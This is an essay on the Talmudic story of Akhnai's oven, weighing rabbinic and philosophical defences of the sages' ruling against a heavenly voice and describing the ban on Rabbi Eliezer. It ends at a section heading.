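Bednarsh thinks the end of the story counts against Nissim Gaon. When God says that his children have defeated him, he implies that he really had ruled for Eliezer and that the sages prevailed against him anyway.

The objection is strongest against the reading of "in every place" as a hint, because if the sages did what the voice told them, they would have defeated nobody. It is weaker against the reading of the voice as a test, because an examiner who sets a trick question might well laugh and admit defeat when the pupils see through it. But the story never mentions a test, and God does not say that his voice was misleading.

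Some rabbis have translated the verb so that God is not defeated. Yeshivat Har Etzion cites Tzvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century commentator, who suggests that *nitzchuni*, "they have defeated me", may come from *netzach*, "eternity". God would then be saying that his children have made his Torah eternal. Aspaqlaria reports a similar explanation from Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading American rabbi of the twentieth century. A reader, Yehoshua Kahan, replies there that the form is an ordinary past tense with "me" as its object, and he doubts that the rabbis ever use this verb to mean "make eternal".

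The story supports Kahan. When Joshua scolds the walls, he speaks of scholars who "defeat one another" over halakhah, in Sari's translation, and the Hebrew verb has the same root as the one in God's remark. God's remark sounds like an echo of Joshua's, with God as the scholar who lost the argument. Even if Chajes is right about the word, his reading does not make the voice unreliable. In his reading, God rejoices that the sages rejected heavenly voices, and God could rejoice at that even if this voice had told the truth about the oven.

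## The defence that a settled procedure is worth some wrong rulings

Nissim of Gerona accepts that heaven ruled for Eliezer, so he has to defend the sages without doubting the heavenly voice. In his view, God wanted them to follow their vote even when it was wrong, because a settled way of deciding the law is worth more than a correct ruling on the oven.

Nissim relies on Deuteronomy 17, a passage he returns to several times in his collected sermons. In it, Moses tells the people to take cases too hard for a local court to the high court, in the place God will choose, and not to turn aside from its verdict, "right or left".

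### Why scholars decide and not prophets

The seventh discourse, which Sefaria's *Derashot HaRan 7* gives in Hebrew and English, starts from an old teaching that God taught Moses both sides of every later dispute. This puzzles Nissim, since one side must be wrong. For example, Shammai said that the duty to set aside a portion of one's dough begins at one *kav*, a measure of volume, and Hillel said two. Nissim answers that Moses learned the disputes without their solutions, along with the rule to follow the majority and obey the judges of the day. Each generation's sages may therefore decide as they see fit, even against earlier sages who were greater and more numerous, and the people must follow them whether or not they are right.

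In the eleventh discourse Nissim explains why God gave this power to scholars. Even in an age that has prophets, they do not prophesy all the time, and God knew a time would come when there would be none. If only prophets could settle doubts, people would then wander looking for God's word and not find it. There would always be scholars, however. He adds that people can check a scholar's argument, while a prophet's sign may be a trick.

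These are good reasons not to make the law depend on prophecy, but they do not show that a court should ignore a heavenly message that has already arrived. A village that sees a doctor once in ten years needs its own way of treating fevers, but it has no reason to send the doctor away when he comes.

Part of Nissim's answer is that judges must rule by their own reasoning. In the seventh discourse he writes that the sages would have violated the Torah by declaring the oven pure, since their reasoning led them to call it impure. He reads the legend of Rabbah bar Nahmani the same way. The scholars in the heavenly academy knew from God that the doubtful case of skin disease was pure, but they called it impure because their reasoning led them to. They sent for Rabbah to learn what human reason requires when properly applied to the Torah, and he showed them that they had reasoned badly, or perhaps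 had been lazy students in life. Nissim says that if they had still outvoted Rabbah, they should not have acted on his opinion.

Abraham, in *The Oven of Akhnai*, similarly thinks the story teaches sages to rely only on their own judgment and the law's rules, whatever the majority or the truth may be. Nissim would not go that far, since he thinks that the truth matters and that the system usually reaches it.

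The twelfth discourse (Sefaria, *Derashot HaRan 12*) compares a prophet's authority with a sage's. A prophet only passes on what he has heard, so people must obey him if it is true and must not if it is false. They must obey a sage whether he is right or wrong. Nissim's example is a dispute between Rabban Gamaliel and Rabbi Joshua over the date of Yom Kippur, a fast day on which Jews may not travel or handle money. Gamaliel ordered Joshua to come to him with his stick and his money on the day that was Yom Kippur by Joshua's count, and Joshua came. This is the same Joshua who refused the heavenly voice, so he applied the principle even when it went against him.

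### One Torah or many

Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, gives the best-known reason for obeying a mistaken court. In his comment on Deuteronomy 17:11, which OU Torah's *Right and Left* translates, he imagines someone who is as sure that the judges are wrong as he is that he can tell his right hand from his left. He must still obey them, even if it means eating fat he is certain the Torah forbids, or executing a man he is certain is innocent. Nahmanides argues that God gave the Torah on the basis of the judges' understanding, even if they err. The Torah is a written text, and people will disagree about new questions. Without a final court, their disputes would multiply until the one Torah became many.

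Nahmanides adds that the doubter should suppose the judges are right, since God protects those who serve in his Temple from error. This second reason doesn't apply to people who have conceded that the court is wrong, but the danger of the Torah becoming many Torahs still gives them a reason to obey.

One can also read Nahmanides as saying that the court's ruling is the law, in which case the judges have made no mistake. Judah Loew of Prague (the Maharal), a sixteenth-century rabbi, is clearer that a court can be wrong. OU Torah quotes him as saying that a court that calls a pure thing impure has made a mistake, but that anyone who follows the ruling fulfils a commandment, because following it keeps disputes from multiplying.

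*Sefer HaChinukh* also says that it is better to put up with one error and have everyone remain under the sages' good judgment. The Hebrew passage appears in *Neither Right Nor Left* (2011), a sheet of sources on the verse. As OU Torah's *Left or Right* summarises the argument, if each person interpreted the law for himself, practices would vary endlessly, all under the name of Judaism.

To illustrate this danger, Nissim quotes a passage from the Talmud in his twelfth discourse. According to the passage, Israel had no lasting disputes while the high court in the Temple settled the questions that lower courts could not answer. Then the schools of Shammai and Hillel filled with students who had not studied enough, and the Torah became like two Torahs. This is why the law is so hard on a "rebellious elder", a scholar who defies the high court. He is liable to death, and the court may not pardon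 him even if it wants to.

But these two schools continued to intermarry. An annotated Hebrew edition of the discourses includes a related question for its readers. Why do Jews need a high court if they have had none for two thousand years and the Torah seems to have stayed united despite all their disputes?

This is a fair challenge to the idea that one disobeyed ruling would ruin the religion, but it is an imperfect test, because Jews in those centuries did not each follow his own opinion. Nissim himself says that the Talmud's rulings bind later generations because a majority of the many sages of that time agreed to them. And the two schools could apparently intermarry only because they warned each other about which matches to avoid, which takes a good deal of trust between rivals. A community that allowed two laws would probably survive, but it would have to keep up this kind of cooperation.

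Abraham, in *Does Halachic Ruling Reflect the Truth?*, lists three possible purposes of a majority vote: finding the truth, keeping the peace or establishing what the group wants. He prefers the third, while *Sefer HaChinukh* holds that a majority is also more likely to be right. If the sages concede that their majority is wrong, they can no longer defend the vote over the oven as a way of finding the truth. Nissim, Nahmanides and the Maharal can then appeal only to keeping the peace and to God's command to do so.

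### The poison objection

In the eleventh discourse, Nissim himself raises the hardest objection to his view. He believes that God forbade things because they damage the soul, even where nobody knows how, so a mistaken ruling could do harm. He says it could do none if God had no reason for the commandments beyond his will. A thing would then be impure only because God wanted people to treat it that way, and God also wants them to follow the sages.

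Not everyone in the tradition agrees with that premise. The Mishnah tells people to silence a man who praises God in prayer for pitying nesting birds, and one explanation in the Talmud is that the commandments are decrees, not acts of pity. Nissim says that pity cannot be the reason for the commandment about nesting birds, since the Torah lets people slaughter and eat animals, but he replies that even a decree has some reason, known or not.

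Suppose the sages declare an impure thing pure. Medieval physicians graded drugs by how strongly they heat or cool the body, with the fourth degree the strongest. A drug "hot in the fourth degree" would still act according to its nature even if every physician agreed it was mild. Likewise, the sages cannot make a forbidden thing harmless by agreeing that it is. Nissim follows this reasoning to its awkward conclusion, that people would do better to ask a prophet or a heavenly voice, since they would then learn what the thing really is.

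His first reply is that no better arrangement is possible. He compares this to the body's power to draw in food, which nobody could live without. Occasionally it draws in something unsuitable along with the good food, and the person falls ill, but the general benefit outweighs this loss. The Torah likewise guards against the constant danger of division by giving doubtful cases to the sages. Great sages make fewer mistakes than lesser ones, and the rare mistake is worth bearing.

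Bednarsh traces this idea to Maimonides. In Part 3, Chapter 34 of the *Guide of the Perplexed*, his main philosophical work, Maimonides argues that the law aims at the common case and may harm some individuals. He says the law cannot adjust to different times and people, unlike medical treatment, which a doctor adjusts to each patient.

The reply works well for errors that nobody notices. But Nissim says the sages could tell that the ruling was wrong, whereas the body cannot tell what it is taking in. The comparison with the body therefore doesn't justify following a ruling one knows to be wrong, any more than it justifies eating a mushroom one knows to be poisonous.

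"Rare" also understates the consequences of a wrong ruling. Bednarsh speaks of an inaccurate ruling about one particular oven, but the majority's view became the law for every oven built that way. But if the sages erred, they erred by being too strict, calling a pure oven impure. People may lose some ovens as a result, but the ruling shouldn't do them the kind of harm that Nissim says forbidden things do, so the oven is a much easier case for his defence than Nahmanides' forbidden fat.

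Nissim's second reply is that the harm never happens. He argues that obeying the sages is what God loves most, and that the good this does the soul removes any damage the forbidden thing would have caused. Similarly, he says, if someone eats harmful food believing it is good for him, his belief removes the harm unless the food is extremely harmful.

This comparison fails once the sages concede that they are wrong. The eater's belief protects him, and people who know that a ruling is mistaken don't have that belief. The merit of obedience might protect them anyway, but the verse Nissim cites for this, "to obey is better than sacrifice" (1 Samuel 15:22), is an awkward choice. The prophet Samuel says it to King Saul, who has disobeyed a command that God sent him through Samuel, so the obedience it praises is to a message from heaven.

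If obedience cancels the harm, it is also unclear why the sages should try hard to get the law right. The annotated edition includes this among its questions for readers. Nissim could perhaps answer that some errors are too extreme for obedience to cancel, though he makes that exception for food and not for rulings. Aryeh Leib Heller, an eighteenth-century authority, gave the bolder answer to the poison objection that the sages' ruling changes the thing itself.

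### When the court calls right left

The rabbis who explained "right or left" disagreed about how far obedience goes. According to the Sifrei, an early rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy, people must listen to the judges even if they call right left and left right. Nissim takes this to cover judges who are completely wrong. In Rashi's version, the court tells you that right is left, but the Steinsaltz Center's *You Shall Not Deviate* translates the passage as describing a court that only *seems* to you to have confused the two. In that milder version, the judges may be right and the listener mistaken, so he can obey without conceding that they erred.

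The Jerusalem Talmud, in the tractate Horayot, says that one must obey judges only when they call right right and left left. Nachum Segal Network compares this passage with the Sifrei and finds that the two seem to be exact opposites.

The Mishnah at the start of Horayot also counts against Nissim. If a court permits something by mistake, a person who relies on its ruling owes no sin offering. But a scholar who follows the ruling knowing that it is wrong does owe one, as a Yeshivat Har Etzion lesson on the passage explains. In the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis ask how this can be an inadvertent sin when the man knew the law, and they suggest that he wrongly thought the duty to obey the sages applied even here. His mistaken belief is very close to what Nissim teaches in the seventh discourse, that the individual must follow the majority even when he knows it is wrong.

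*Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture* argues that these sources form one coherent position, a broad duty to obey the high court with an exception for rare cases of obvious error. The sources may also be compatible because the Mishnah's court has only permitted something. A scholar who thinks the fat is forbidden can decline to eat it without breaking any ruling, and he creates no second Torah as long as he does not teach others to do the same. But someone who thought the oven was pure could not use it as such without breaking the court's ruling that it was impure. This explanation does not fit Nahmanides, however, who tells the doubter not to ask how he can eat the fat.

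If the duty to obey stops at obvious errors, Eliezer's colleagues would struggle to defend their ruling as binding, since heaven's announcement made the error obvious. They could answer that an error counts as obvious only if the Torah's own sources show it, and that the status of an oven with sand between its rings is open to argument. But this answer only limits the evidence that a court may use, and the judges would still know that heaven had declared them wrong.

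### The charge of rule worship

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" because they justified a rule by its good results, but kept to it even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. The charge also applies to Nissim's defence. If everyone in the study hall knows that Eliezer is right, they can all vote with him, and there will be no quarrel and still one Torah. Nissim therefore needs a reason to keep the rule against heavenly evidence in the one case where everyone knows that it gives the wrong answer.

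The Talmud itself criticises judges who follow rules too closely, saying that Jerusalem fell because its courts judged by the law of the Torah. Isaac Abarbanel, a fifteenth-century commentator quoted by OU Torah, takes this to mean that the judges applied the general law without asking whether a particular case needed something else. He gives the example of murder, where the Torah's conditions for execution are so strict that a court that always followed them would never execute a murderer, and murderers would multiply.

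The best answer to the charge is that somebody has to decide when the rule has failed. Suppose the high court settles a thousand disputes, each with two possible answers, and gets 960 right, while one scholar is certain every time that the court is wrong. If people must obey the court unless they know it is mistaken, this scholar will disobey a thousand times. His followers will avoid the court's 40 errors but make 960 new ones, and the community will have two practices on every question.

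A narrower exception, only for cases where the whole court knows that its ruling is wrong, would avoid this. The oven seems to be such a case, so a defender of the sages has to point to the effect on later disputes. Once a court has changed its ruling because of a heavenly voice, the next scholar who loses a vote has a reason to produce another, and the judges must decide which voices count and how sure they need to be. People who were not in the room have only the court's word that the case was special, so a majority that wanted to escape an inconvenient law could claim that everyone had heard heaven speak.

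Jonathan Sacks, in *Creativity and Innovation in Halachah*, similarly reads "not in heaven" as a conservative doctrine, directed against people who would use a heavenly voice to bypass text, precedent and consensus. Judges who have no doubts about the voice in the case before them can still reject it for this reason.

Abarbanel's reading of Deuteronomy 17 weakens the answer, because he does let someone decide when to make exceptions. He takes "right or left" to mean that the high court may depart from the general law when a particular case requires it, and that the people must then obey. So perhaps the sages could have declared Akhnai's oven pure as an exception and left the rule about voices alone. But Abarbanel's judges act on a reason that others can examine, such as a rise in murders. Nothing set this oven apart from others of the same design, so the only reason to exempt it would have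 been the voice.

The argument from precedent still works after the sages have conceded that the voice is genuine and right about the oven, because it depends on other cases in which they will be less sure. Its strength depends on how many false voices would follow and how much harm they would do. Even a small risk to the legal system might be enough to justify a wrong ruling about an oven. The risk would have to be larger to justify eating fat that really does damage the soul, and enormous to justify executing a man whom the judges know to be innocent. Nahmanides does not draw these distinctions.

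If the sages also granted that a true voice would speak in every future dispute and that everyone would recognise it, the argument from precedent would lose its basis. There would be no doubtful voices to sort out and no disagreements for a vote to settle.

The voice in the story said that the law agrees with Eliezer everywhere. Had the sages believed it, they could have taken every question to him, and the community would have had a single Torah without any votes. So the wish for unity does not explain why they preferred the vote to Eliezer, at least while he lived. Nissim's point about prophets explains it better, because Eliezer would die one day and the community would then need its scholars again.

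## The defence that the sages' ruling makes the law

Nissim of Gerona defended a ruling that he believed was wrong. A bolder defence is that the ruling was right because the sages made it so. If God gave human judges the job of deciding the law, Akhnai's oven was neither pure nor impure until they voted, and the heavenly voice had no legal fact to report. The sages could then admit that God is far wiser than they are and still say that their ruling was correct.

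### Truth that rises from the earth

Aryeh Leib Heller comes close to this in the introduction to *Ketzot ha-Hoshen*, his commentary on the civil part of a sixteenth-century law code. According to Bednarsh, he starts by asking why the Zohar, the main work of Jewish mysticism, praises people who find new ideas in the Torah, since the Torah already contains any true idea and nobody should teach a false one.

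Heller answers that God gave the Torah to human beings, not angels, and wanted them to settle its meaning with human minds, even if their conclusions are not true by the angels' standard. Grossman (2015), in *Ketzos Hachoshen "Truth and Torah in Human Hands"*, translates the legend that Heller uses. Before God created man, the angels argued about whether he should. Kindness was in favour because people would be full of kindness, and Truth was against because they would be full of lies. God threw Truth to the ground, and when the angels protested, he said that he wanted truth to rise from the earth. Heller takes this to mean that the truth will be whatever the sages agree on by human reasoning. Bednarsh adds that Heller answers the poison objection by saying that God adapts even the spiritual effects of things to the sages' rulings.

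But Heller still believes in a heavenly truth that the sages can miss. He calls their Torah a "Torah of kindness", and cites a remark in the Talmud that kindness means something other than truth. So he could accept that the voice spoke the truth by heaven's standard but deny that the law uses that standard. However, the voice said the *halakhah* agrees with Eliezer, and halakhah is the law people on earth live by. Heller has to give the word an unusual sense or say that the voice was mistaken.

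Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority in twentieth-century America, had a more practical reason to distinguish two kinds of truth. In the introduction to his collected rulings, *Igrot Moshe*, he asks how he can publish them when great scholars of the past refused to rule for fear of getting the law wrong. His answer starts from the Talmud's saying that a judge has only what his own eyes see. He argues that a judge who does his honest best to reach a right and true verdict has found the truth for the purpose of ruling, even if it is not the actual truth, and has a duty to rule by it. The Hebrew text of the introduction is in Valley Beit Midrash's *Introduction to Igrot Moshe Feinstein* (2021).

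Feinstein finds the same idea in a legend about Moses, who goes up to heaven and sees God tying crowns to the letters of the Torah. Moses asks what is holding God back, and God answers that a man called Akiva will one day derive heaps of laws from every stroke. Feinstein thinks the crowns mean that God was making the letters kings, who rule through the sages who read them. When the sages disagree, people must follow the majority's understanding, even if God's opinion was different. In his view, God will not decide anything further because he agreed from the start to whatever the sages would understand.

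Nissim of Gerona would also tell people to follow the ruling on the oven, but he would call it an error that binds them. For Feinstein, the ruling is true in the only sense that concerns a judge. A community that says God handed over the decision must also say who received it, and the English notes that accompany Feinstein's text raise a worry about his answer. According to the notes, Maimonides gave this power to the high court, whereas Feinstein gives it to the individual great rabbi.

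### Yom Kippur on the wrong day

The calendar is the clearest case of a ruling that makes law. A Jewish month begins with the new moon, and in the time of the sages a court declared the new month after hearing witnesses who had seen the moon. The date of every festival depended on the court's declaration. One such declaration started the quarrel in which Rabban Gamaliel ordered Rabbi Joshua to travel on the day Joshua thought was Yom Kippur.

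In the translation of *Mishnah Rosh Hashanah* in the Posen Library, two witnesses said they had seen the new moon at the proper time, though it was not visible on the following night. Gamaliel accepted their evidence. Dosa ben Harkinas called them liars, asking how anyone can testify that a woman has given birth when her belly is still swollen the next day. Joshua saw Dosa's point, and Gamaliel then sent his order.

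Two colleagues gave Joshua reasons to obey. Rabbi Akiva quoted Leviticus on the festivals "which you shall proclaim" and concluded that the only festivals are those the court proclaims, whether at the right time or the wrong time. Dosa, who had just called the witnesses liars, said that anyone who questions Gamaliel's court must question every court since Moses.

Dosa and Akiva offer different defences. Dosa worries about the stability of the courts, as Nissim later would, and his argument leaves open the possibility that Joshua would be carrying money on the real Yom Kippur. If Akiva is right, the real Yom Kippur is the day the court proclaimed, so Joshua would be carrying money on an ordinary weekday.

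The Babylonian Talmud strengthens Akiva's argument. The Hebrew consonants for "them" in these verses can also spell "you". In the passage, which Hayes (2015) translates in *What's Divine about Divine Law?*, Akiva counts three such words and takes them to mean that "you" may fix the festivals even if you err by accident, err deliberately or are misled. Joshua replies, "Akiva, you have comforted me." His relief makes most sense if Akiva had persuaded him that he would not be breaking the fast at all.

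Other ancient Jews thought that no court had such a power. The community that produced the Dead Sea Scrolls at Qumran used a calendar of 364 days, in which each festival always fell on the same day of the week. Jewish Review of Books' *God's Law in Human Hands* quotes a scroll that warns members not to bring the festivals forward or put them off. They believed that God had fixed the dates at creation, so to them a court that moved Yom Kippur would have been wrong about its date.

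The oven is a harder case for this defence than the calendar. Leviticus, at least as Akiva reads it, tells people to proclaim the festivals, but no verse tells them to proclaim which vessels can become impure. The sages have to rely on a general command, such as the one Rabbi Jeremiah quotes, "After a majority to incline", and they can get that command only by dropping a "not" from the verse.

A court also can't change facts by declaration. Sefaria's *The Oven of Akhnai and the Anxiety of Rabbinic Authority* cites a ruling in the name of Rav, a third-century sage, about a woman who remarries after two witnesses testify that her husband is dead. If he then turns up, the court tells him, "You are not he." The court can decide whose wife she is without changing the man's identity.

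The same page summarises an article by Christine Hayes, a scholar of the Talmud, who finds that early sages in the Land of Israel used bold powers of this kind fairly freely. Later Babylonian sages avoided using them and tried to soften what earlier sages had done, yet the grandest claims for rabbinic authority come from Babylonia. Joshua's retort in the oven story may therefore be bolder than anything the people who passed it on would have done.

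### Forty-nine reasons each way

Anyone who says that a ruling makes the law needs a view of what God gave Moses at Sinai. The Israeli philosopher Moshe Halbertal distinguishes three medieval views in *The history of Halakhah, views from within* (1994). 18Forty's *Why the Confusion?* explains them through the question of why the sages disagree so much if the law came from God.

Halbertal calls the first the retrieval model. Abraham ibn Daud, a twelfth-century Spanish writer, held that the sages invented almost nothing. In his view, Moses received the whole law, and disputes arose because students had not spent long enough with their teachers to learn the details. If that is right, a heavenly voice is what the sages need, since it could tell them what the students had missed.

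Maimonides thought this a strange and unpleasant idea, because it casts doubt on everyone who handed down the law. In his view, which Halbertal calls cumulative, nobody ever disputed a law that came down from Moses. The sages disagreed only about laws they worked out themselves, using rules of interpretation that Moses had received. According to Aspaqlaria's *Halakhah*, he thought a judge is still looking for a true answer, which a voice from heaven might presumably know.

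Only the constitutive model supports the bold defence. Yom Tov Asevilli, a Spanish scholar known as the Ritva, states the model most clearly in his comment on the voice that called the views of both Hillel's and Shammai's houses "words of the living God". French rabbis had asked how this could be true when one house forbids what the other permits. They answered that God showed Moses forty-nine ways to forbid each thing and forty-nine ways to permit it. When Moses asked about this, God said that the sages of each generation would decide.

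On this view, before the sages voted on the oven, the Torah gave good grounds for calling it pure and good grounds for calling it impure, and no further fact determined which was the law. A wiser mind might see all ninety-eight grounds where the sages saw three or four, but it would not find a verdict among them.

However, the passage the Ritva is explaining fits poorly with his view. In it, the heavenly voice goes on to choose Hillel's house, though he holds that God left that kind of decision to the sages.

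The phrase "words of the living God" also does not have to mean that the law is open. Elsewhere in the Talmud, two sages disagree about why a man in the Book of Judges grew angry with his concubine. One says he found a fly in his food, and the other says a hair. Elijah reports that God has been quoting both of them, and explains that the man overlooked the fly but then grew angry when he found the hair. Each sage is right about part of what happened, and that does not depend on anyone's ruling.

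The modern rabbi J. David Bleich defends a more moderate view in an essay on Sefaria, *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I, Introduction, The Methodology of Halakhah*. He says that if two competent and honest scholars draw opposite conclusions from the same sources, both conclusions are Torah, and a ruling between them is a practical necessity. So students still say the blessing over Torah study before they read the opinions of Shammai's house. He adds that the law could vary from place to place until the high court ruled. In Rabbi Eliezer's town, people chopped wood and boiled water on the Sabbath to prepare for a circumcision because he had permitted it, even though the same acts were a capital offence in a neighbouring town.

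If God held one fixed opinion about chopping wood, then half of these people were unknowingly committing a capital crime, which is hard to believe. It is easier to say that each town's authority made the law there. But one could also say that one town was mistaken and God excused it.

### Whether impurity is a fact

Many scholars discuss these questions using two terms that Yohanan Silman introduced in the 1980s. According to Lorberbaum's *Halakhic Realism*, Silman calls a law "realist" if it follows from the properties of things and "nominalist" if it comes only from God's will. A realist thinks of impurity almost as a substance that death creates in a body and water removes.

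Realism weakens the sages' case, since God presumably knows better than they do whether an oven can absorb impurity. But nominalism in Silman's sense does not help them either. If an oven is impure only because God wants people to treat it as impure, a message from God is the best possible evidence of its status. The sages also need to claim that God wanted them to decide.

Hayes (2016), in *A Response to the SBL Forum*, uses the terms more fittingly. She calls a legal system nominalist if mind-independent facts do not always outweigh other considerations, such as social goals. The rabbis sometimes say openly that they saw the new moon today but will declare the month tomorrow, and she finds nothing like this at Qumran. She now prefers the terms "formalism" and "essentialism", because readers kept taking "realist" to mean "realistic". Jonathan Klawans, reviewing her work in Ancient Jew Review's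 *Divine Law* (2016), agrees that the contrast helps explain rulings the rabbis accepted while knowing they were wrong, but doubts that it is enough to explain the ancient disputes over the calendar.

Lorberbaum also distinguishes between two kinds of impurity. The first, which some people have believed in, acts on the world outside the law, as demons might. The second affects only what the law requires. He suspects that much of the "realism" scholars find in the second kind is only a way of speaking. If the oven's impurity is of this kind, it consists only of rules about what people may do with the oven and the bread they bake in it. The bold defence then looks much better, because the voice could not have known some hidden property of clay and sand that the sages had missed.

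The rabbis probably never settled on one theory. Rubenstein, in *Nominalism and Realism Again*, thinks their law was too varied, and the rabbis too mixed a group, to fit a single one. He reports that some scholars find Eliezer's rulings especially realist, and that one of them, Daniel Schwartz, thinks Eliezer's colleagues banned him for this reason. Rubenstein replies that in the story they ban him for refusing to accept the majority's decision. Nothing in the story suggests that Eliezer thought impurity was a substance while the others thought it was a label.

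### What the sages were arguing about

If the vote made the law, it is unclear what Eliezer was trying to prove with "every answer in the world", or what his colleagues thought was wrong with his answers.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a game in which the players at first keep score themselves and later appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer still has to apply a rule, such as what counts as a goal, and he can get it wrong even though his ruling stands. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. This scorer cannot make a mistake, but players can only guess what he will say, and showing him that the ball had crossed the line would be pointless.

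Nissim of Gerona treats the sages as the first kind of scorer, whose rulings are final but can be wrong. The bold defence risks treating them as the second kind, which does not fit how they behave. They argue from texts and precedents, and Bleich insists that a judge who starts from the conclusion he wants makes a travesty of the process.

According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart also thought that legal rules have gaps in which judges have a limited power to create law, but he denied that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. The case of Akhnai's oven could fall in such a gap, since it lies between the Mishnah's two rules for cut ovens. The sages could have argued about which precedent was closer, as judges do in new cases, even if no answer was already the law.

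This is probably the most plausible version of the defence, but it applies to fewer cases. The voice backed Eliezer "in every place", and his disputes cannot all have involved gaps in the law. *Jewish Judicial Process* (1979) describes some leading medieval scholars as inclined to think there is only one correct decision. It also warns that the evidence is mostly indirect, because the great authorities were practitioners and seldom wrote legal philosophy.

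People who believe in a single right answer can explain the debates more easily. Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes *Midrash Shmuel*, a commentary on the Mishnah's ethical sayings, according to which only one side of a dispute has the truth, but both deserve credit because objections bring the truth to light. If nobody objects, everyone may be mistaken. This explains why the sages should hear Eliezer out but gives them no reason to ignore the voice.

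The defence also has to account for courts' mistakes. The Mishnah in Horayot discusses what happens when a court permits something by mistake, and even Akiva, defending the calendar, says "even if you err". Gamaliel could be wrong about which night the moon appeared and still fix the date by his declaration. But nobody in the study hall disagreed about where the oven's sand was or whether clay covered the rings, so the sages could only have been wrong about the law. If they could be wrong about that, there was already a law for the voice to report. The defender has to say that courts can err where the law is clear, and that it was not clear here.

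### Whether God could take the decision back

Even if the sages made the law, someone had to give them the power to make it. A minister can issue binding regulations because parliament has let him, and he can't use that power to show that his authority doesn't depend on parliament. Likewise, the sages base their claim to decide on verses they believe God wrote, so in refusing the heavenly voice they still obey God, though indirectly.

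In a passage that Sefaria quotes, the scholar Daniel Boyarin has Joshua tell God that God gave up the right to interpret his own Torah, as its author and even as a divine voice, when he said, "It is not in heaven." A ruler who publishes a law normally keeps the right to explain or change it, even if readers of a published novel may feel free to ignore what the novelist later says about its meaning. So Boyarin's Joshua has to show that God gave up this right, not just that the Torah was published. His evidence is a verse that in its own setting means only that the commandment is within reach.

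Boyarin seems aware of this, since he adds that Joshua is creating the Oral Torah as well as describing it. That may be historically true, but it is circular as a defence, because if Joshua's speech created the sages' authority, they did not have it when he began to speak.

Even if God did give the sages the power to decide the law, the voice might have been God's way of taking it back, as a king can dismiss a judge he appointed. One answer is that the voice told the sages what the law was, but not that they had lost the power to decide it. A king who tells his judge that a verdict is wrong has not yet dismissed him. But this answer would not work against a second voice that announced, "From now on I decide."

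Feinstein would answer that God agreed from the start to accept the sages' understanding, and so is bound by his word. Bleich appeals to the doctrine that the Torah can never change. He argues that clarifying a law changes it, so heaven can't resolve any doubts after Sinai.

A legend among the texts Hayes collects also pictures God as bound by human procedure. God has vowed to destroy Israel and regrets it, but he does not simply drop the vow. Moses wraps himself in his cloak, sits down like a sage, asks God whether he regrets the vow, and releases him from it. In another of these texts, Moses objects to punishing children for their parents' sins. God says that Moses has taught him something and cancels his own decree.

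These stories fit the idea that God is willing to share the making of the law, but they come from preachers and are weak evidence about courts. A parable in the same collection also shows a limit to this idea. A king gives each of two servants wheat and flax. The foolish servant leaves them as they are, while the wise one bakes bread and weaves a cloth to cover it. God is said to have given the Torah as wheat and flax. The wise servant made something new, but the king could still have found the bread badly baked when he came home and looked at the table.

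The defence therefore depends on what God did as a lawgiver, and hardly at all on his wisdom. If a stranger who knew more law than all the sages together had walked into the study hall and sided with Eliezer, Joshua could not have quoted "It is not in heaven" to him as the stranger's own promise, because the stranger had made none of the rules and so had no authority to hand over. The sages might still have had other reasons to send him out.

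## The case for Rabbi Eliezer and the harm done to him

Nissim of Gerona, Heller and Feinstein all explain why the sages could rule against heaven. Eliezer has his own complaint, because the sages overruled him too and then punished him. The second half of the Talmud's story describes the punishment and the damage that followed.

### The ban

After God's laughter, the story goes back to the day of the vote. As translated in the Bronfman Fellowship's *Authority, Politics and Pluralism*, the sages collected the things Eliezer had declared pure and burned them. Then they agreed to ban him, which meant his colleagues had to stay at least four cubits (about two metres) away from him.

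Eliezer's student Akiva offered to tell him about the ban, fearing that a tactless messenger might cause the destruction of the whole world. Akiva dressed in black and sat down four cubits from his teacher. Eliezer asked why this day was different from others, and Akiva said it seemed to him that Eliezer's colleagues were keeping their distance. Eliezer tore his clothes, took off his shoes, sat on the ground and wept. A blight then struck a third each of the world's olives, wheat and barley. Whatever Eliezer looked at that day burst into flames.

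Gamaliel, who as head of the court was responsible for the ban, was at sea when a wave rose up to drown him. He guessed that Eliezer was the reason. He stood up and told God that he had not acted for his own honour or his family's, but for God's, so that disputes would not multiply in Israel. The sea grew calm, and God seems to have accepted this reason. Rashi, whom Luban cites, explains that the ban warned others not to keep disputing the majority's decisions. Nahmanides gives a similar reason for obeying a mistaken court.

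But Gamaliel's sister, Imma Shalom, was married to Eliezer. From then on she kept her husband from saying *tahanun*, a prayer of supplication said with the face lowered, because she feared what God would do to her brother if Eliezer poured out his grief. People do not say this prayer on the day of the new moon. One day she miscounted the month and thought the new moon had come, or, in another account, she went to the door to give a beggar some bread. When she came back, Eliezer had his face down, and she told him that he had killed her brother. A ram's horn sounded from Gamaliel's house to announce his death. (If she did miscount, Gamaliel died because of a mistake about the length of a month, which was a matter for his own court.)

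Eliezer asked how she had known. She quoted a family tradition that all the gates of heaven may be locked except those for the prayers of people wronged with words.

### Wronging people with words

Her saying connects the story to the chapter's subject. The Talmud is discussing a clause of the Mishnah which says that people can wrong one another with words just as they can in buying and selling. The Mishnah gives small examples of such wrongs: asking a merchant the price of something one does not want to buy, reminding a penitent of his past, and reminding a convert's child of what his ancestors did.

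Luban quotes the sages as going on to say that shaming someone in public is like spilling his blood, and that it would be better to throw oneself into a furnace. Shortly before the oven story, in Sefaria's *Top Talmud Passages Everyone Should Know*, Rav warns husbands that hurting a wife brings quick punishment because her tears come easily, and in the oven story itself, Eliezer's tears also bring punishment.

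Nobody in the story insults Rabbi Eliezer, and Akiva tells him as kindly as he can that his colleagues have voted to shun him. The wrong must therefore lie in the news itself, so Luban takes humiliation to be the subject of the whole discussion.

Scholars disagree about how the saying about the gates came to be in the story. According to Roszler (2026) in *The Kidnapping of Rabbi Tarfon*, David Rosenthal thinks the story already included the saying when the Talmud's editors used it here. Jeffrey Rubenstein argues, convincingly in Roszler's view, that the saying is a stock phrase of later Babylonian storytellers. If Rubenstein is right, those storytellers may have shaped the ending to fit the topic. On either account, someone chose to put the story among the laws about hurtful speech, when it could have gone with the laws about courts.

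### The Jerusalem Talmud's version

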